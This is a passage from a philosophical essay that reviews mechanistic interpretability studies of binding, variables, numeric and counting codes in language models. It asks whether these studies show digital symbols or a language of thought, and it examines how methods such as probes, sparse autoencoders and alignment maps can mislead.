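In LLaMA-30b, names and countries have separate tag vectors, but the experiment was the same. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences from 500 texts and measured accuracy against the original text, after correcting for the model's general preference for some answers.

| Tags swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
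|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy near zero after the swap means the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the swap had merely damaged the model, the model would still have picked the right country about half the time. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

Simple addition is enough here because each word has its own vector, so no single vector has to hold two tagged words.

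The tags also work across topics. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the differences between the tags and replaced them with differences measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the original task, 0.80 with tags from sentences about people's favourite foods, and 0.71 with tags from sentences about coloured shapes. With random vectors it was 0.31, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. The tags therefore seem to be markers that the model can attach to many kinds of content, as a program can use the variable x for anything.

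### Following a chain of variables

A variable in a program can also refer to another variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs with lines such as "k = 2, j = k, w = j", followed by a question about w. Each program had 17 lines, including irrelevant assignments, and reaching the answer took up to four steps.

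The network first learned only that the answer is a number, which gave an accuracy of 12 per cent. It then learned to favour numbers on the first two lines and reached 56 per cent. Eventually it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent.

To trace the chain in the trained network, Wu and colleagues changed the starting number, say from 2 to 5, and copied single vectors from the new run into the old one. If copying a vector changed the answer to 5, that vector was carrying the value. In layers 6 to 9, the value moved from the end of one relevant line to the end of the next. The network used the same attention head, a part of a transformer that copies information between positions, in both the second and third steps.

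Wu and colleagues also separated the code for numbers from the code for variable names. Of the 256 main directions in which the vectors varied, they found 10 that best predicted the number and 26 that best predicted the name. Swapping only the number directions between two runs had the intended effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name directions worked 87 per cent of the time.

They conclude that the network uses its activation vectors as addressable memory, a kind of memory Piccinini thinks brains lack. The transformer's design provides the storage, and in this network, training added a way to address it by variable name. His argument about memory therefore doesn't apply to transformers, even at the level of activations.

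### Heads that track a word's role

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama3-70B, a large model with no special training for the purpose. They gave it two examples of a pattern, such as "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", and then "cup hat" to complete. The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "cup", whereas for an ABB pattern it would be "hat". The model got 95 per cent right, even though the words were arbitrary and it couldn't rely on associations between them.

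Yang and colleagues found three types of attention head that do most of the work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within an example and record whether the third has the role A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the role of the missing word.
- Retrieval heads, in late layers, fetch the word that has this role.

To find the first type, they compared texts such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". The third word is the same in both, but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying certain heads' outputs at that word from the second text into the first pushed the model towards the ABB answer, which the word's identity can't explain. The heads were also necessary, since disabling the highest-scoring heads of any type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers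 had that effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

This is good evidence for an abstract representation, but the representation may not be a symbol for a single word's role. There are only two patterns, so the third word has role A exactly when the whole pattern is ABA. A head that recorded "this is an ABA text" would pass the same test, and that record would have no constituents.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, provide some evidence for roles of individual words. They trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task with one complete example. In early layers, the vector at the final position recorded which of the two question words had role A and which had role B, regardless of the pattern. Later layers rearranged this information according to the pattern to produce the correct word. These networks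 developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types, so they only partly resemble Llama3-70B.

### Why training produces roles at all

The debate over tensor products did not settle why training would produce reusable parts when a less structured solution would also work. Li and Webb studied this question by varying the training data. They computed the average vector for each role at the third word, swapped the two averages, and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer.

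They measured this once a network reached 95 per cent accuracy. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 50 words never switched, and those with 100 words switched 5 per cent of the time. With 500 words or more, the rate was close to 100 per cent. With the vocabulary kept at 100 words, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the rate from 5 to 95 per cent. Even a plain network without attention switched 100 per cent of the time when the vocabulary was large.

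In another experiment, each word had the same role throughout training. The networks still scored almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but the swap rarely worked. With a small vocabulary, the networks also failed when the words exchanged roles.

So varied data seems to matter more than network design. This fits the view of Griffiths and colleagues that networks acquire symbol-like abilities because symbolic systems, such as grammars and programming languages, generated much of their training data. It also suggests an explanation of systematicity, which Fodor and McLaughlin demanded. When the training data is varied enough, shortcuts tied to particular words stop working, and the network learns a general solution. However, the evidence comes from small networks and two artificial tasks, and some networks with small vocabularies still developed the role code after much longer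 training.

### Three ways to find the same word

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving a word. A short example shows how they separated them. The first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the second question into the first run, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what the copied vector contains:

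| Content of the copied vector | Mechanism | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| The second pair | Positional | jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann | Lexical | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Reflexive | pie |
| Nothing relevant | None | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is necessary because the vector at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't contain the later word "tea". The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". It must first obtain a pointer to "Tim" and then use it to retrieve the name.

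To check that the vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. The copied vector did not make the model output "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output "cod".

For the first and last few pairs in a list of 20, position largely determined the answer. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the others were words from neighbouring pairs. The researchers summarised the pattern in a formula that scores each candidate i:

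score(i) = hump around the position + spike at the lexical match + spike at the pointer's target

The hump is wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. For Gemma-2-2b, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's average output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions based on position alone, treated as an exact index, scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every candidate the same probability. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

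The role of position seems to conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that changing the apparent positions of the names or countries hardly affected LLaMA's answers. Both findings can be right if a model numbers the pairs as it reads them and later uses these numbers instead of the words' locations.

The wide hump could reflect a graded code, in which each position is blurred, or sharp positions that are sometimes off by one or two. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted it to averages over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, and an average can't distinguish between the two.

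### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models. They found that the vector for a number a is roughly a fixed matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry increases steadily with a. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, completing one turn each time a increases by T. Combining a line with a circle makes a helix, and here several circles share one line.

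A network can add numbers on such circles by rotating, which adds their angles. For 7 + 5 on the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The total is 432 degrees, one full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the total is 25.2 + 18 = 43.2 degrees, which is the position of 12.

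Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix. They ran the models on a sum with a different first number, inserted the helix's vector for the original number, and measured how much the score for the original answer rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised the score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09.

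They also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the rotation itself, so they inferred it from its inputs and outputs.

The experiments used only whole numbers, so they don't show whether the helix is a graded code, as it appears to be, or a digital one. For whole numbers, the circle with T = 2 has just two positions, even and odd, and the circle with T = 10 has one position for each final digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal notation as a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. Whole numbers that they left out of the fit fell where they should, but this doesn't show what happens between whole numbers. One test would be to insert vectors for values between 7 and 8, such as 7.5. The code would be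 graded if the model's answers shifted gradually from those for 7 to those for 8, but if they jumped at some point, the ten positions would work like digits arranged in a ring.

### Character counts on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of a graded code. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model gets no image of the page, so it has to track how many characters the line already contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In one example, the line had 42 characters out of 50 and the next word, "aluminum.", needed another ten, so the model started a new line.

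Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. They also found ten features (directions in the activations) that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, much like those of place cells in a rat's brain. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

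Changing the count in these six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the dimensions had a large effect only where a line break came next.

The model also uses the curvature. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the count is slightly smaller than the width. The vectors for the count and the width then match closely, which signals that the end of the line is near. If the count were a single number on a straight line, the heads could only stretch or shift it.

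This code fits Piccinini's definition of a digit less well than the helix does, because the definition requires that the system reliably tell digits apart. Probes trained to identify the exact character count were typically off by about five, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign of noise in the model's own code. The vectors for 41 and 42 characters are therefore neighbouring parts of a continuous range rather than two separate symbols.

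### Is a pointer a digit?

In an ordinary computer, a pointer is a string of digits that gives the address of a memory cell. A network can point without digits by comparing vectors. Suppose two stored words have the labels (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attention head uses the search vector (0.9, 0.1). The dot products of the search vector with the labels give scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If the head multiplies these scores by 10 and then converts them into shares of attention with a softmax, the first word gets 99.97 per cent. It gets 99.8 per cent if the search vector is (0.8, 0.2) and 73 per cent if it is (0.55, 0.45). The pointer is therefore almost all-or-nothing when one label matches much better than the other, and graded when the matches are close.

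Feng and Steinhardt's tags behave similarly. In LLaMA-13b, they erased the tags of two pairs and added artificial ones, made by mixing the natural tags in various proportions. Most mixtures worked, including some far outside the range of the natural tags, as long as the two pairs' tags differed enough. As the tags became more similar, accuracy fell towards 50 per cent. A new vector could therefore serve as a new tag, whereas a digital code has a fixed set of types, and a voltage between two of them is an error.

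A classicist could reply that the model never produces these artificial tags itself. In ordinary texts with two pairs, it may use just two fixed tags, which it distinguishes almost perfectly. But even these tags would not be digits by Piccinini's definition, which also requires that a system can string digits together in a definite order, as in 12 and 21. The model matches tags with each other, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it processes them as a string.

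The variable names in Wu and colleagues' network come closer. There are 26 of them, they appear in a definite order in the program, and the network tracks them almost without error. But the swaps replaced one name with another, so they don't show whether variation among vectors for the same name affects later layers.

The lexical and reflexive pointers each pick out a single word, which also seems digital, but their strength varies with the word's place in the list and with how close the other mechanisms' targets are.

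These networks have something that does the job of variables and pointers, which Classicists sometimes treat as the mark of a digital computer. In most cases its code is either nondigital or not yet tested. That helps Nonclassical LOT, which needs binding to be possible without digits. It doesn't show that the networks have a language, because linking Alice with France requires much less than combining whole sentences.

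### Does a curve tell us about sentences?

The counting curve shows that a language model can hold a quantity in a nondigital code, but it doesn't show that the model's code for sentences is nondigital. A car can show distance travelled on a digital display and fuel with a needle, and the needle is no evidence about how the display works. Defenders of Classical LOT can accept graded codes for quantities, since Quilty-Dunn and colleagues already allow other formats alongside a language of thought.

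The choice of task may also explain much of the contrast. Similar codes for 41 and 42 are useful because being off by one usually matters little. The roles A and B have no order, and a blend of the two would be useless for completing a pattern. Even in the same model, researchers are therefore likely to find curves when they study counting and something like symbols when they study abstract patterns.

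Evidence about sentences has to come from the parts of the model that bind words to roles. The artificial tags are one example. Yang and colleagues found another in the symbol abstraction heads, whose outputs were similar for words in the same role but also carried some information about which word it was. A classical symbol for the role would be the same for every word. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra information could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter. But they did not remove it to see whether the model's answers changed, so later layers may ignore it.

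An experiment could combine the two lines of research by telling a model that Alice has 40 apples and Bob has 43, then gradually moving the model's representation of Alice's number along its curve. If the model becomes steadily more likely to answer that Alice has more, while its answers about Bob's number stay the same, then the representation of Alice's number is a constituent with a graded value. Such a constituent would be much closer to Piccinini's proposal than a curve or a tag alone.

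### Where a probe for one mechanism fails

A probe for position would work well on the short lists used in most earlier studies. In the middle of a list of 20, it would often be wrong even when the model could still find the right word by the lexical or reflexive route, and a researcher might conclude that the model had lost track of the list. A probe for the lexical signal would miss different cases. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the lexical term from their formula, its match to the model fell from 0.94 to 0.75 for questions about the last word in a group, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 for questions about the first.

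The balance also changes with text length. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for much of the first half of the list. A probe that is accurate on short texts therefore may not work on long ones.

Language models sometimes bind words together without using tags. Feng and Steinhardt gave the model Tulu-13b multiple-choice options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then replaced only the vectors at the end of the options with those from a text in which the letters were swapped, and nearly all of the model's answers reversed. The vector for an option seemed to contain its letter directly, so a probe that compared tags would not have detected the connection.

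Wu and colleagues' network keeps an old shortcut alongside its general method. If the answer is on the first line, the network's first two layers usually send it straight to the final position. A researcher who edited the later links of the chain might then see no change and wrongly conclude that the network can't follow chains. The researcher couldn't tell from the network's accuracy, which is over 99.9 per cent, that it has two methods.

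A probe can also read a different variable from the one it was trained to predict. Suppose the last two words are "cup hat" and a researcher trains a probe on ABA texts to predict the answer, "cup". The probe might have learned to read either the answer or the word with role A, since these are always the same in ABA texts. In an ABB text, the answer would be "hat", but "cup" would still have role A. Li and Webb found that on ABB texts, probes from early layers got every answer wrong because they were still reading the role, while probes from late layers got the answers right. A score of zero is far below chance, which suggests that the probe is reading something systematic.

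A linear probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in character counts, although the model represents the count along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to study line breaking with only probes and copied activations, and made little progress. They later realised they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

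## Tests on systems whose true code is known, and the errors they reveal

Gurnee and colleagues had no sign that their early readings of Claude 3.5 Haiku were wrong until they had a better account of how it breaks lines. If researchers have built a system themselves, or understand it completely, they can check every reading against the facts and measure how often a method reports structure that isn't there and how often it misses real structure.

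### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A simulation recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know how its transistors form logic gates, and how the gates form units that fetch, decode and carry out instructions. A successful analysis would have recovered something like that description.

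| Method | What it reported | What the chip really does |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are needed for only one game | They do simple jobs, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors are strongly tuned to brightness | The ones examined have no direct connection with brightness |
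| Predict one region's activity from another's past activity | The decoders affect the status bits; in Pitfall, the accumulator does not affect the registers | The first claim is right and the second is wrong |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about the processing |

Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. The other 385 seemed to matter for some games but not others. A researcher who disables a unit in a language model and finds that the model gets worse only at passive sentences has the same kind of evidence. The unit may do some general job that the model happens to need for passive sentences.

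Jonas and Kording had complete data, and several of the readings were correct but limited. But they had no way to get from correct facts about the parts to the organisation of the whole. Researchers who study language models also have complete access to the system, and they can't assume this will protect them from the same failure.

### What a failed search for digits is worth

An anonymous reader raised Jonas and Kording's chip experiment as an objection to Piccinini, and one of its results supports the reader. When Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching over regions of the chip, they got smooth signals that looked much like brain recordings. A strictly digital device can therefore look graded to anyone who records only averages.

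Another result supports Piccinini, who argues that a digital code needs precise clocks. One of the six components closely followed the chip's clock, so at least one standard method can detect such a signal. However, Jonas and Kording recognized the clock signal by comparing the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Nobody has a comparable list of known signals for the brain, and Jonas and Kording point out that the brain's own rhythms might act as clocks.

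Piccinini's reply relies on earlier work on the same chip. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, photographed the surface of a 6502, stripped the chip down to its lowest layer and photographed it again. They traced the outlines of every layer and worked out from the overlaps how more than 20,000 components were connected. They made only eight errors and caught them all while tracing. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, the team mapped a second chip the same way, simulated the two together and ran real Atari games. Michael Steil then used the circuit diagram to explain how the processor works.

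Piccinini treats this as a success where the neuroscientific methods failed, but the tasks were different. James and colleagues recovered the wiring, and Jonas and Kording started from wiring reconstructed by the same team. The neuroscientific methods failed to get from the wiring to the chip's organisation. Steil could do this because he knew that the chip was a digital computer and what its instructions were. The example shows that a person who knows what to look for can find a digital architecture in a complete wiring diagram, but neuroscientists have no such diagram of a human brain.

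Piccinini also rightly replies that anyone who proposes a hidden Classical architecture should provide evidence for it. But a lack of evidence counts strongly against a theory only if, were the theory true, the search would probably have found some. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a system contains a digital code and uses a method that never reports one falsely. If the method finds nine out of ten such codes, a failed search lowers the probability from 50 to 9 per cent. If it finds only one in five, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. The detection rate has to be measured on systems known to contain a digital code, and nobody has done this for most of the methods researchers use on activations.

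### A code with reusable parts and a code without them

McCoy and colleagues tested their method, DISCOVER, on two kinds of network that they built with known codes to copy lists of letters. In one, the encoder produced a TPR. In the other, the encoder was a table with a separate random vector for every letter in every position, so the vectors for C in third place and C in fourth place were unrelated. Both encoders added up the vectors for the whole list.

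They trained only the decoders and left the encoders at their random starting values. Training might have given the table systematic structure, and it would then no longer have been a known case of a code without reusable parts. Researchers have reported such structure in word2vec, an earlier system whose word vectors also come from a plain table, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

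All ten instances of each network copied lists with more than 99 per cent accuracy. DISCOVER fitted both kinds of network well on the letter-position pairs used for fitting, so a researcher relying on that fit would have reported reusable representations of letters and positions in a network that had none. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs during fitting, the formula still predicted them well for the TPR network but failed completely for the other. It failed because that network's table holds information about a pair, such as C in third place, only in that pair's own entry.

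A good fit to familiar pairs thus tends to suggest symbols that are absent, and withholding pairs corrects this error. But to withhold a pair cleanly, McCoy and colleagues had to keep each structural position at a fixed place in the string, which limited the material they could use. The evidence for reusable parts in GPT-OSS therefore comes only from one sentence pattern in each grammatical task, a subset of the syllogisms, and programs with lists of exactly three letters.

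The method can also miss parts that are present if it is fitted without the penalty on extra dimensions. For the small transformer that interleaves letters through a single vector, the formula was right on 54 per cent of lists with two unseen pairs when fitted without the penalty, and on 97 per cent when fitted with it.

The two test networks are also extreme cases. A trained network might share parts among common words and store rare combinations whole, and the experiment doesn't show what DISCOVER would output for such a mixture.

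### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is another kind of known system. It has learned nothing, so any structure in its activations comes from the input or the network's design. It tests whether what the probe finds depends on training, while a control task tests the probe itself.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the normal version of each model and versions with random weights. A separate language model was given the words on which a unit was active, wrote an explanation of the unit, and used the explanation to predict which words in new examples would activate it.

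In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, and the autoencoders often reconstructed the activations with similar accuracy. The explanation results for the largest model overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

A further condition suggests why the explanations work for random networks. Heap and colleagues took the trained network and replaced the vector for each incoming word with fresh random noise, so that "cats" had a different vector every time it occurred. The explanations then did little better than chance. In a random network, "cats" always enters as the same vector, even if that vector is arbitrary. Much of that vector survives to later layers, where an autoencoder can find it, and "active on the word cats" is an easy explanation to write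 and check. Heap and colleagues also consider that random networks may make activations sparser than the input, and they leave open how much each process contributes.

This error biases a search for a language of thought towards finding symbols that aren't there. A unit that is active exactly when the text contains "cats" looks like a mental word, but it may only reflect a token of the input that the network is carrying forward. The autoencoder is right that the activations record the word, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network has a code of its own.

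Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained networks from random ones, which was how widely each unit's activity was spread over different words. Units in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while in trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if units there respond to something more abstract than a word. But a wide spread proves little unless it comes with a good explanation, because units in the noise condition had a wide spread as well.

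The obvious safeguard is to repeat every analysis on a random network, but the results depend on how the weights are randomized. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same average and variance as the trained ones. These networks gave results closer to the trained network's than Pythia's weights before training did, so they are the stricter comparison. The baseline also has to match the subject matter. In an earlier study of transformers that process chess games, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

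Comparing a trained network with a random one takes extra computing, but the more serious problem is that researchers may subtract too much. A trained network has to represent the fact that the text said "cats", and it may use the vector that carried this information in from the start. Researchers who discard everything that also appears in a random network will then discard constituents that the trained network uses. Interventions can identify these constituents, because changing the vector for "cats" should alter a trained network's answer in a sensible way.

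### Simple features hide complex ones

Even in a trained network, the most visible features may not be the most important. *Representation biases* (2025) compares networks trained on an easy and a harder task with networks trained on the easy task alone. Their activations look very similar, although only the first group can do the harder task. The similarity reflects the computations they share for the easy task, and the simple features that stand out do drive behaviour. But someone who examined only the activations could easily overlook the computations for the harder task.

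Many methods measure success by how much of the variation in the activations they explain, so they can score well while missing information that later layers could use. Suppose a network holds the vector (10a, b), where a is 1 if the text is about pets and −1 if it is about farming, and b is 1 if cats are chasing dogs and −1 if dogs are chasing cats. If all four combinations are equally common, a accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or about 99 per cent. A summary that keeps only the first number therefore explains almost all the variance but omits who is chasing whom. The next layer can still use both numbers equally by dividing the first by ten.

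Complex features can also take several forms. A network that records whether the subject and object are the same animal could have a single unit for "same", or one unit for "both cats" and another for "both dogs". A researcher who looks only for the first arrangement will miss the second. *Representation biases* could measure the role of such alternatives because it had a list of all the possible patterns, which it acknowledges is usually impractical for natural systems.

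If language models have the same bias, tests on them will tend to miss symbols that are present. They are more likely to miss roles than fillers, because a plain sum is enough to record the fillers. A researcher could then find the words easily, fail to find their roles, and wrongly conclude that the network has concepts but no sentences.

It helps to rank directions by how much they change the network's output instead of how much they vary. In the toy network, reversing the sign of b would reverse the answer about who is chasing, which would reveal that b is important. This kind of check partly protects DISCOVER, because if its formula neglected a small but important constituent, the network would give wrong answers when it received the formula's vectors. But the check works only if someone thinks to test the right question. If no test sentence depends on who is chasing, the network's behaviour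 will look perfect without b.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

So far, interventions have been the way to check doubtful readings. But they are no longer a meaningful check if the researcher can describe the activations in any way at all.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine a common way of testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher looks for an alignment map, a reversible function φ that turns an activation vector into new numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variables. An intervention then has three steps:

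1. Apply φ to the activation vector h.
2. Replace the numbers that stand for one variable, such as the subject, with those from another sentence.
3. Apply φ in reverse and let the network continue from the result.

An intervention counts as a success if the network's output changes as it would under the algorithm. Most researchers restrict φ to linear functions, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ is unrestricted, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can produce every possible output.

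A catalogue of sentences shows how this could happen. Let a network represent four sentences by arbitrary serial numbers:

| Sentence | Network's code | φ(code) |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase cats | 4 | (cats, cats) |
| cats chase dogs | 17 | (cats, dogs) |
| dogs chase cats | 92 | (dogs, cats) |
| dogs chase dogs | 31 | (dogs, dogs) |

To change the subject of "cats chase dogs", the researcher looks up the sentence's code, 17, in a table and finds the pair (cats, dogs). The researcher changes the pair to (dogs, dogs), looks up its code, 31, and replaces 17 with 31 in the network. The network then behaves exactly as if it had read "dogs chase dogs". Every such edit succeeds, even though no part of the code stands for the subject and all the structure is in the table that the researcher supplied.

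A network can match an algorithm even if it can't do the task. The reverse step can produce activations that never occur when the network reads a sentence, so φ only has to yield some activation that leads to the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model completes sentences such as "Ann and Joe had a book, and Joe gave it to" with the right name. With a powerful enough map, 100 per cent of the interventions succeeded in language models with random weights. They also found matches for the smallest Pythia models, which can't solve the task even after training. In another task, about whether pairs of objects are equal, earlier researchers had found that the first layer matched the algorithm more easily than later ones. The difference vanished when Sutter and colleagues allowed more powerful maps.

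This error strongly biases the test towards finding symbols that are absent, and it is harder to notice than the errors of an overly powerful probe because the evidence consists of successful edits. Restricting φ to linear functions would remove it. No fixed matrix and shift could turn the serial numbers in the catalogue into the four pairs, because the numbers lie on a line and the pairs are the corners of a square. But the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always do so. A linear map may miss a constituent that the network stores along a curve. The dilemma in their title is that they know of no principled way to choose between a narrow map, which can miss real structure, and a broad one, which can find anything.

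They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, which suggests a partial solution. Researchers could report the success rate for a series of increasingly powerful maps, on the trained network and on a random one. If a simple map works for the trained network and only a complicated one works for the random network, training has changed something relevant. This comparison doesn't establish how simple a map has to be before its variables count as the network's own. Researchers could also test the map on combinations left out while building it. If "dogs chase cats" were missing from the catalogue while the researcher built φ, the researcher couldn't work out from the other three rows that its code is 92.

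DISCOVER is less exposed to this problem than the usual method, which trains the map to make the interventions succeed. Its formula allows only one matrix and one shift, and McCoy and colleagues fit it to the activations instead. There is still freedom in the choice of roles, which a parsing program assigns before the fitting starts. In five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the best scheme also had the most roles, and so the most numbers to adjust. McCoy and colleagues answer that extra roles don't explain the results in general. In the programming task, for example, a scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed one with 1,329.

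### How the errors change if the code is nondigital

Averaging distorts digital codes the most, because it turns sharp states into smooth curves, as it did with the microprocessor. If a network's code is graded, averaging still loses detail but doesn't make it look like a different kind of code. The other errors are mostly worse for a nondigital code.

Words carried over from the input text are an example, because they are already digital in the text and the units that record them are the easiest to explain. If the network otherwise uses a graded code, a researcher who trusts the explanations will mistake the most digital part of the activations for a typical part. If the network uses a digital code, the researcher would be wrong about where the symbols came from but right about their format.

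The bias towards simple features also affects digital and nondigital codes differently. If the code is digital, later layers ignore small variations within a type, so a summary can drop them without harm, although it may still miss an entire symbol that causes little variation. If the code is nondigital, the small variations may carry part of the content, such as how strongly the context favours one reading. Dropping them makes the code look more like a set of symbols than it is.

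Unrestricted maps are also harder to guard against when the code is nondigital. They can use any difference between two activations, however slight, even if the network doesn't use it. With a digital code, a researcher could first round each vector to its type, leaving only the differences between types. Rounding a nondigital code would remove content along with the accidental differences.

Researchers could use systems whose code is known to measure how well they distinguish the two kinds of code. The networks that McCoy and colleagues built aren't suitable for this, because every letter in them is either fully present or absent. Researchers could instead build real versions of the two toy networks that illustrated the nearest-symbol test. Both would share a TPR encoder that produces blends, but one network's decoder would round the blends and the other's would use their proportions. If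 the test couldn't distinguish these two networks, researchers would have little reason to trust its result on a language model.
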